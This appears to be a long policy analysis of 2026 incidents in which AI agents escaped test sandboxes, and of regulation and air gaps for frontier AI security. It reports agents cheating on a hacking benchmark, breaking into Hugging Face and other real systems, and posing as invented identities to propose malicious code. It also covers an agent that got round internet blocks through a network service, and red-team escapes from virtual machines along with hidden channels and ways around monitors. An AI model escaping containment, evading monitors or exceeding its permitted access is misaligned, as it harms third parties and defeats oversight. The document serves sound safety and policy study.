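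The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. Some agents read the board and declined to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

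Models are therefore more likely to try to get out of a sandbox when their task is impossible, especially if they have no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after using examples from the incident to improve its monitoring. The tests also ran without the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, attempts to compromise its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

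### Tests connected by mistake

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, meant to run its tests offline. It told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access.

In one test, the name of a made-up target happened to match a real web address. The model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. In a 4 August post, OpenAI (2026) said the site had a basic security weakness and that the model had also found and used a password there. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. It paused the tests and told the people affected.

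The model did not have to get past any barrier in this case. Telling it that it was offline probably made things worse, because that gave it good reason to treat every website as fake.

By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four similar incidents, in which its models broke into real systems from tests that a wrong setting had connected to the internet. Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet* notes that OpenAI's account of the Irregular incident closely matches one that Anthropic had published shortly before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. But it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings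 were real, so the false instructions they had been given do not fully excuse them.

The cases at Meta and Google are harder to classify. Meta confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

The Indian Express reported Google's case in September 2026 under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The word "breakout" suggests that Google meant to isolate the test, but it doesn't show whether the model got through a working barrier or someone had forgotten to set one up.

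### Tests connected on purpose

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Their task was to break into three connected networks that AISI had built. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not cover what they could do on the internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to what followed.

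AISI ran the test 122 times. In ten of those runs, models took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, according to Lupa.cz. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to propose malicious code for someone else's software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

GPT-5.6 Sol reused a password-like token that another company's agent had left in public view. It also opened accounts with outside services and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. This setup did not work, and AISI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

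The known harm was therefore very small, but in the Mythos 5 case that was because a stranger was careful. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

Connecting such tests to the internet can make them more realistic, because a model that can't look anything up may seem less dangerous than it would be in the hands of a criminal with an internet connection. But a tester could get much of that realism by copying a large collection of hacking tools into the test environment beforehand.

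On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services and opened public and private files. Such a task normally needs the web, so the agent's internet access was probably deliberate. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September.

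The same review found many more cases in which agents had logged in with exposed passwords, reached parts of websites meant for internal use, or got around paywalls. OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by late September and more than 100 by late October. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi accused OpenAI of negligence before July and slow disclosure afterwards, with much of the news released on Friday afternoons. But he thought the company had since been much quicker to pause work and strengthen security.

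### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs in July. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run remained on hold. The reasons included the July incident and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety rules.

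OpenAI then tightened its isolation. It required a stronger sandbox for code written by a model and for any software that a model could take over by feeding it malicious output. It also redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one machine or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, because in July one shared server had given agents a route to both. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to all work on hacking. Safety research would move to the new environments first, so that the pause would delay it less than other work.

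Monitoring also became much more extensive. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. The company estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

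### The escape on 20 September

By September OpenAI was training its frontier models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live one, but on 20 September one of them still reached the internet.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how the agent was asked to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. The search tool returned unrelated results, and the environment blocked the agent's attempts to use other search engines. The agent then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's files in the stored web, and searched them for the answer.

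When that failed too, the agent found that a supporting network service could still pass messages to the outside world. It used this service to contact a public chatbot and tested the connection by asking for the capital of France. After the chatbot replied, the agent sent 18 more questions. Most contained clues from the task, but in four the agent asked for ways to search the web or open a wider connection to it.

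This model was doing an ordinary search exercise, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. A laboratory that strictly isolated only its hacking tests would not have isolated the search exercise. No one has reported any damage from this incident, and a few questions to a chatbot are trivial compared with the break-in.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person started looking at it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to. About two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. Detection was far faster than in July, when the alert that exposed the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet. The response was still slow for an agent that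 can send a message every few seconds.

OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services the same way, according to Mediafax. The monitoring system had rated some of them as less serious than they were. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted had counted as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had reached an outside service. A containment monitor should count any such request as a failure, whether or not the agent gets what it wanted.

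The company stopped the run and paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It blocked the route in two independent ways, either of which should be enough alone. It also decided not to continue training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". It is worrying that the model tried to get out despite the penalty.

Training resumed on 1 October, so the second pause lasted 11 days at most.

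### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explained that frontier training and most testing now take place without live internet access. One reason OpenAI gave was that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

A statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) indicates that OpenAI had already built its "offline world" before the September escape, and that the model got out of it. The October post therefore announced a policy that had already failed once, along with the repairs. Many news reports nevertheless presented the policy as a new decision prompted by the escape.

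Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet* reports that the offline environment contains a search index, copies of web pages and a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents also keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer. They can communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised them to contact. The message board gives them an approved place to do some of what they improvised in July.

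A model in this environment can practise choosing search terms, following links, comparing sources and working through long research tasks. OpenAI can also give it simulated applications to use.

A model trained offline can't learn from anything that needs a live response. A stored copy of a shop's website shows the prices, but the model can't place an order unless engineers build a working imitation of the checkout. It also can't read today's news, negotiate with a real person, or find a page that nobody saved. This could matter commercially because OpenAI sells agents called Dots that browse the web and use applications for their owners. A model trained only on copies will use many live websites for the first time after release.

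OpenAI says training does not require the live internet. That is plausible for most skills, but UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well the substitute compares with unrestricted use of the live internet.

The stored web should also help research. Engineers can test two versions of a model on exactly the same pages, which makes the results easier to compare. They can also remove the answers to a test, which they can't do on the live internet. In September they had evidently not removed everything, since the agent found the benchmark's files in the stored web.

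Gaps in the collection can also lead an agent to look for a way out, as the September agent did after its search tool found nothing useful. A fuller collection would make this less likely, as would checking that the collection contains enough to solve each task before that task is used in training.

### Weaknesses the testers found

Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, a practice called red-teaming. The agents worked on isolated copies of its infrastructure. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), they had access to code and configuration details and pursued goals such as contacting an outside server or crossing an internal boundary.

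OpenAI runs its agents in virtual machines, simulated computers meant to keep a program separate from the real computer underneath. The attackers escaped from several kinds of virtual machine. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also exchanged messages through shared hardware, without any network connection. OpenAI says it reported and fixed vulnerabilities in the virtual machines and now monitors for hidden communication.

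The red team also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Its developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they released one after OpenAI contacted them. The exercise helped outsiders as well as OpenAI, but the flaw shows how much a sandbox depends on other people's software.

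After July, OpenAI reduced the number of services through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for recording measurements, keeping logs and checking users' identities. The most important weaknesses were in these remaining services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the red team found "vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", and that these vulnerabilities allowed limited forms of internet access. OpenAI responded with software patches and tighter network restrictions.

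The company concluded overall that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This allows for routes that were difficult to use, or that the monitors would have detected. In September the monitors did detect the agent's activity, but it still had more than two hours of internet access.

However, the attackers knew the code and configuration, which a model in training often would not. Their failure to find an easy, hidden route is therefore fairly good evidence about models of similar ability, but much weaker evidence about the next, more capable generation. OpenAI has therefore sensibly reserved computing power to keep repeating the tests, and it considers the results when deciding whether training can safely proceed.

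Outsiders have checked only part of this. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, were investigating that month's incident alongside the security company CrowdStrike. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

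### Is any of it an air gap?

OpenAI's training environment uses network isolation, not an air gap. Diario TI reports that the company acknowledges keeping some outside connections so that staff can operate and monitor experiments. Restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, identity checks and traffic filters separate the model from those connections, but all of them depend on software or network equipment working as intended.

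OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes stricter-sounding "network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet". Such perimeters control what traffic may pass but do not physically remove the link. The post also says that the July incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings.

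The red team attacked copies of the infrastructure, which may have been more strictly separated than the original. But "isolated" could describe anything from a firewall to a room with no outside cable, so this does not establish that OpenAI has an air gap anywhere.

Some of the remaining connections would be easier to secure than others. Measurements and logs only have to travel outwards, so they could go through a one-way gateway that lets nothing back in. That would have stopped an agent from receiving a chatbot's answers, but not from sending out data or an attack. Identity checks usually require messages in both directions. OpenAI could keep the whole identity system inside the isolated network to avoid an outside connection, but it would then have to maintain and update a second system.

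The policy applies to frontier training and most testing, so some tests may still use the live internet. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not specified what those safeguards would have to achieve. Without stated criteria, competitive pressure could easily influence the decision to lift the restriction.

### The case for and against going further

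InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Punto Informatico describes this as the same step OpenAI took, which would mean that Anthropic had ended live access during training, but InfoCom's wording could also describe a partial restriction. Neither report mentions an air gap or gives technical details, so it's unclear whether Anthropic's arrangement is as strict as OpenAI's.

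An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that almost every one of their posts attracts five to ten comments asking why the laboratories don't simply disconnect their models. The engineer replied that training needs many kinds of tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing training environments.

Each new tool or changed environment would have to cross the air gap, and every crossing could let something harmful in, as happened at Natanz. If thousands of researchers each needed a transfer every day, nobody could check every transfer carefully. The laboratory would have to move most of its development work behind the air gap as well, so that researchers could change an environment without carrying anything across.

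Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He called this a "huge overhead" and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company that did it alone.

The first part of Adler's objection is true of the simplest air gap, a single building with no outside line. The draft SL5 standard would instead let staff work from city offices connected to the data centre by encrypted links, though its authors are unsure whether such links could withstand an attack by a state. Containing a model is probably less demanding than keeping out a state. The link would have to connect only to another isolated room, so an agent inside would need to get through the encryption equipment or persuade someone in the office to help it escape.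 Researchers could then stay in San Francisco, but they would still need separate computers for email and the web, and secure offices take time to build.

His point about acting alone is partly right. A company that isolates its own models bears the whole burden, while its competitors' models can still break into other people's systems. But isolation has some benefits regardless of what competitors do. If OpenAI alone had physically disconnected its tests, Hugging Face would have avoided the July break-in, and OpenAI would have avoided at least some of the delay that followed.

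Adler was talking about disconnecting whole data centres, a much bigger demand than disconnecting one hacking test. ExploitGym had a fixed list of 898 tasks, so OpenAI could probably have copied the necessary software onto a separate group of machines before the test began. It would also have had to copy the model's weights there and protect that copy from theft.

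## Who could set and enforce a security standard

OpenAI chose to take its frontier training off the live internet, and it could reverse that decision on its own. Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and has since loosened them. For companies to keep to a security standard when it becomes inconvenient, someone outside them probably has to set it and check that they follow it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines how the United States enforces security rules in other industries and sketches versions for AI. It draws on a review of existing regimes and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025. The text refers to seven regimes but lists eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, other sensitive defence contracts, cloud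 services for government, health records and payment cards. The list does not include aviation or biosafety.

The evidence is also limited because some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration and few of the interviewees worked at an AI laboratory. Little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are, so the researchers could not tell which regime gives the best protection. Their study is more useful as a record of how enforcement fails.

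### Four things a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs a capable institution to run it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance.

The office that enforces America's health privacy law was understaffed. It oversees more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. An AI regulator would oversee only a handful of frontier developers, so it could manage with a small staff if it could hire people who understand the technology.

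Requirements can prescribe a measure or an outcome. A rule that every site must have a fence is easy to check, but makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals on an open campus. An outcome rule would allow locks on the building instead, which would work better, though an inspector would have to judge whether they were good enough. Outcome rules would probably also stay useful for longer in AI, since a rule that no single person can copy the weights would still make sense after a change of chips.

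The evidence is clearest on verification. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required protections, such as a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. But outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to certify payment-card businesses missed known flaws when researchers tested them.

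To enforce a standard, regulators can fine a company, withdraw its licence or contract, or publicise its violations. They rarely use the harshest penalties and usually give the company time to fix the problem first.

### The chemical security programme that lapsed

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security began regulating chemical plants to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) explains how the programme worked. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) identified about 3,200 of some 45,000 facilities as high-risk, mainly from the amounts of certain chemicals they held. Each high-risk facility had to write a plan for meeting 18 performance standards, which covered matters such as fences, access and computer security. CISA inspected these sites, normally every two years, and could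 order corrections.

From 2015 CISA also checked workers and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. It vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The checks cost the agency about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $8 per person and $300,000 per match. This seems cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but the figures don't show whether anyone was.

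The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. He argued that every company already has "a self-incentive to protect hazardous chemicals", according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023).

Paul also said that the rules kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other programmes. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) gives some support to the complaint about duplication. A 2021 GAO review compared the rules with eight other federal programmes and found some overlap with six. It also found possible gaps, because the law exempted certain facilities.

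Most of the regulated companies seem to have wanted the programme back. The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* reports a January 2024 survey of the council's members in which 96% supported restoring it. This suggests they found the burden tolerable, although established companies have less reason than newcomers to object to barriers to entry.

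The programme had still not resumed when GAO reported in September 2026. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to 52 a year later, after cuts across the agency. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

Nobody knows how much security at the plants has suffered. CISA has not assessed it, and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. In CISA's *Can we Afford the Risk?* (2023), a senior official wrote that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average, but did not explain how the agency measured this.

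Congress could require a regular review of an AI law and keep the rules in force until it votes to change them. An expiry date has some appeal because the technology changes so quickly, but it would make it much easier for one senator to end the programme by delaying a vote.

### Electricity standards written by the industry

In the electricity sector, companies draft the security rules and the government makes them binding. The industry set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) after a 1965 blackout cut off power to more than 30 million people. For decades its standards were voluntary, and some companies did not fully follow them. An even larger blackout in 2003 led Congress to make such standards mandatory in 2005, according to the *Reliability Explainer* published by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC.

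NERC's drafting teams write a standard, collect comments and normally put it to an industry ballot before FERC decides whether to approve it. FERC can order NERC to address a problem but cannot "dictate the specific content" of the solution, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010) explained. For example, FERC gave NERC 18 months to write new rules on the risk of attackers tampering with equipment before delivery. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* approved a standard against coordinated cyberattacks on facilities that would each matter little alone.

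This arrangement uses the industry's expertise, but it is slow. Virtual machines have been common in data centres for many years, but NERC did not ask FERC to approve security standards that accommodate them until July 2024. FERC approved the standards in March 2026, and they take effect in April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). An AI company might release several generations of models in that time.

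FERC has tried to speed up the development of reliability standards. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development* (2023) describes changes that let a drafting team finish without a final ballot.

Companies that write their own rules may also include exceptions for themselves. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) addressed concerns about the phrase "per system capability", an exception that companies could have applied to themselves. A 2019 GAO review found that the electricity standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices recommended by a leading standards body.

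AI companies would probably be less cooperative than electricity companies. A failure at one utility can black out its neighbours, so each has an interest in the others' security. Many utilities are also local monopolies that can recover security costs through regulated prices. AI companies compete directly, and each would have a reason to favour rules that slow its rivals more than itself.

### Four options for AI

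Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to improve security at AI companies. The table gives their ratings.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Security gained | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Condition of federal purchasing | Developers who want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
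| Industry certification | Developers who join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

These are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, and the researchers are not entirely consistent about them. Elsewhere in the study, they call the burden of industry certification moderate.

The mandate would need a new law and a regulator in the Commerce Department. Developers who use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model would face the strictest rules, including regular audits and mock attacks by government testers. These developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours.

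This threshold is easy to apply but, like the limit in the MAGIC proposal, it would need frequent tightening as training becomes more efficient.

In the researchers' example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach the $400 million limit after 78 days. The regulator could also halt the company's frontier training, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

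The purchasing condition could start sooner because it would not need a new law. For models that handle top-secret data, it would require the equivalent of SL5, which is stricter than the mandate's target of roughly SL3 to SL4. No frontier laboratory is close to SL5, so the government would have to exclude every company from this work or make exceptions. The precedent in cloud computing is discouraging, because approvals took so long that some federal agencies used uncertified services.

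Industry certification works for payment cards partly because a shop that ignores the rules can lose the ability to accept cards. AI companies have no shared network that they could exclude a careless competitor from. Their main reason to get certified would therefore be reputation, unless large customers or insurers began to require it.

### What the law already requires

Several laws now apply to frontier developers, but they mostly require companies to describe their precautions and report incidents. None of the four discussed here sets a specific security level, such as SL3.

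California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. The company chooses the measures, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's best model without the company having to report it under this provision.

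New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes is the first such requirement in a state law. The Defense Department's experience with self-certification suggests that the audits are worth adding. But a company that promises little could pass easily if auditors only check it against its own framework.

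The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not define "adequate".

A voluntary code of practice offers companies one way to show that they comply. A company that signs it has to specify which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. This specification resembles a nuclear site's design basis threat, except that the company writes it. The code also covers models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems, and asks companies to report serious security breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days.

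Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

### Does EU law cover internal tests?

The Commission may soon use its new powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

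By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI could point out that it never intended to release several of the models it was training when its agents first reached the internet.

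But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents attacked real companies. OpenAI could reply that the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape. The Commission would have a stronger case over any model that was already on sale in Europe at the time.

If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a company would be free to test a dangerous model carelessly as long as it had not released it. European lawmakers could close the gap by applying the security duties to any test in which a model can run code or attack software, whether or not the company plans to sell the model.

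### The arguments about a mandate

Supporters of a mandate argue that voluntary security is unreliable because careful companies risk falling behind their competitors, a risk Nevo and Anthropic have both warned about. A rule that applied to every company would let each one invest in security without worrying that its competitors were saving the money.

Opponents reply that AI companies already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the money and skill to do it. Paul made the same argument about chemical plants. It is fairly convincing for theft by a competitor, which would hurt the company directly, but less so for theft by a state that runs the model secretly, or for an agent that breaks into someone else's computers.

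Strict rules might also entrench the largest companies. Mitch and colleagues report that security requirements have deterred some small firms from defence work, especially those with fewer than 50 employees. However, frontier training is already too expensive for small firms. Belfield argues that a high computing threshold would limit the rules to a few companies, and compliance would be a small part of their development costs. The risk to competition would grow if regulators applied the same rules to much smaller models.

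Another objection is that American rules could help rivals in countries such as China that might not have similar ones. This is a good reason to avoid restrictions that slow research without protecting much. But weak security could help those rivals even more, since they could copy an American model instead of training their own. A mandate should therefore begin with measures that make theft much harder but barely slow research, such as regular mock attacks and limits on who can copy the weights.

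### What only governments can do

Even a company that wanted excellent security could not achieve it entirely alone, and staff vetting is the clearest example. DHS considers identifying people with terrorist ties "inherently governmental", so the chemical companies could not continue the vetting themselves after 2023. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer vetting on a voluntary basis, but DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026.

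AI companies would need something other than a terrorist watchlist, which would miss most spies. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could search its records for links to foreign intelligence services and give the company a simple pass or fail. The check could cover foreign researchers, who cannot get an ordinary American security clearance, though the vetting agency would need new legal powers. The government would also need a way for people to challenge a result, since old or incomplete records could lead to an innocent person losing their job.

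Governments also know things about foreign spies that companies can't easily find out. One industry expert told the RAND researchers that agencies share too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. An agency could give security clearances to a few people at each laboratory, or write short unclassified summaries that protect its sources.

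Companies can exchange warnings, but only Congress can protect them from being sued under federal law for doing so. The law that provides this protection lapsed briefly in October 2025. In January 2026 Congress was on course to extend it to the end of September, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Short extensions make it harder for companies to build a lasting system for sharing information.

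Deterrence is another job for governments, since a company can't credibly threaten a foreign state. More than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts contributed to *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as its top priority and better information sharing as its second. The paper also recommends protocols for auditing AI companies. Three of its authors, including the lead author, work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

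Government testers can also use classified intelligence to imitate a particular country's hackers, and can spend longer on an attack than most commercial firms can. CISA's testers once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network. But the government may lack the staff to do this for AI companies. CISA's testing team shrank in 2025, and by May 2026 the agency had limited its on-site penetration tests for chemical companies because it was short of resources.

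## Which kinds of AI work belong behind an air gap

A regulator or company that wants to require air gaps must first decide which work needs them. A public AI service can't run behind an air gap, but a hacking test with a fixed list of tasks may need no outside connection. Most AI work falls between these two cases.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases, including the AI incidents of 2026. What research lost in those incidents was mostly training time. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to Nolan (2026).

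| Case | What needed protection | Direction | Form of isolation | Known failures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | Safety and security systems | Keep attackers out | Layered networks, some with one-way gateways | A worm got into Davis-Besse in 2003 through a forgotten line | Little research to slow, but every change needs evaluation |
| Virology laboratories | People and animals outside | Mainly keep microbes in | Sealed rooms and filtered air | Four escapes between 2003 and 2007 | Papers per dollar fell by half or more for two microbes, partly because of a funding boom |
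| Boeing 787 | Flight controls | Keep attackers out | Network isolation | No reported successful attack | Unknown |
| Wartime Los Alamos | The bomb's design | Keep spies out and secrets in | A guarded town with censored mail | At least four Soviet spies | Unknown, though secrecy slowed one team of calculators |
| Natanz | Centrifuge controls | Keep attackers out | Air gap | Stuxnet came in with authorised people or equipment | Unknown |
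| US classified networks | Military secrets | Keep spies out and secrets in | Separate networks that allowed memory sticks | A worm in 2008, Chelsea Manning in 2010 | No research figure, but nearly 14 months of cleaning up |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Other people's systems | Keep the model in | Network isolation with one permitted server | The Hugging Face break-in | A two-week pause in some RL, longer for the largest run |
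| OpenAI's offline training | Other people's systems | Keep the model in | Network isolation and a stored web | An agent reached a public chatbot | A pause of up to 11 days, and no practice on live sites |
| Hacking tests of Anthropic's models | Other people's systems | Keep the model in | Live internet, sometimes by mistake | Models entered real systems | Several weeks without some training |
| Draft SL5 network | Weights and research secrets | Mainly keep attackers out | Air gap | None, because nobody has built one | Unknown |

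At Natanz and on the classified networks, someone carried the malicious software across the gap. The AI models that got out in 2026 all escaped over a network connection, so a physical gap would have blocked every route they used. Air gaps may therefore be better at containing today's AI models than at keeping out a state, which can recruit staff and tamper with equipment. But nobody knows how well a model could persuade staff to carry something across a gap, because few models have had a reason to try.

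### Five conditions for an air gap

RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard mostly tie isolation to the strength of the attacker or the capability of the model. Biosafety rules also consider the procedure, and the cases above suggest doing the same for AI. The test below is a synthesis of those cases, and no regulator or laboratory has adopted it. An air gap makes sense for a piece of work if all five statements are true:

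1. The possible loss is grave, and nobody could undo it.
2. The threat depends on a network path.
3. The work can go ahead without live connections.
4. Staff can keep the gap intact in their daily work.
5. Weaker isolation would leave too much risk.

Engineers can restore a crashed research server from a backup, but they can't take back model weights that a thief has copied. Weights whose theft would be disastrous in the week training ends may be worth little once competitors have published something better.

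Insiders can leak secrets without a network. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes two such threats that Anthropic warned investors about. Someone might get a job there under a false identity, or outsiders might pressure an employee into sharing secrets. An air gap would make it harder for either person to send files out, but they could still pass on what they remembered.

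Whether staff keep an air gap intact depends on how often they cross it and how slow the approved process is. People who wait three days for a software package will start looking for another way to get it.

The condition about weaker isolation exists because an air gap is expensive. A laboratory can check whether the condition holds by having skilled attackers, including its own models, try to get through the cheaper barrier. OpenAI's red team found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection, which is evidence against relying on network isolation to contain a dangerous model.

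Work that can't be done offline fails the test for an air gap, but it isn't necessarily safe to do on a connected system. If the possible loss is grave enough, the laboratory should redesign the work or not do it.

### Pretraining and agent training

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. An air gap suits this work well if the collection is fixed, at least for a company's most capable models. Staff can bring the data in once, check it as well as they can, and let the run continue for weeks with few further imports. The gap is meant to prevent theft, since a model that only predicts text has no tools to escape with. It does not protect against poisoned files already in the collection.

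Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mathur does not describe these clusters as air-gapped.

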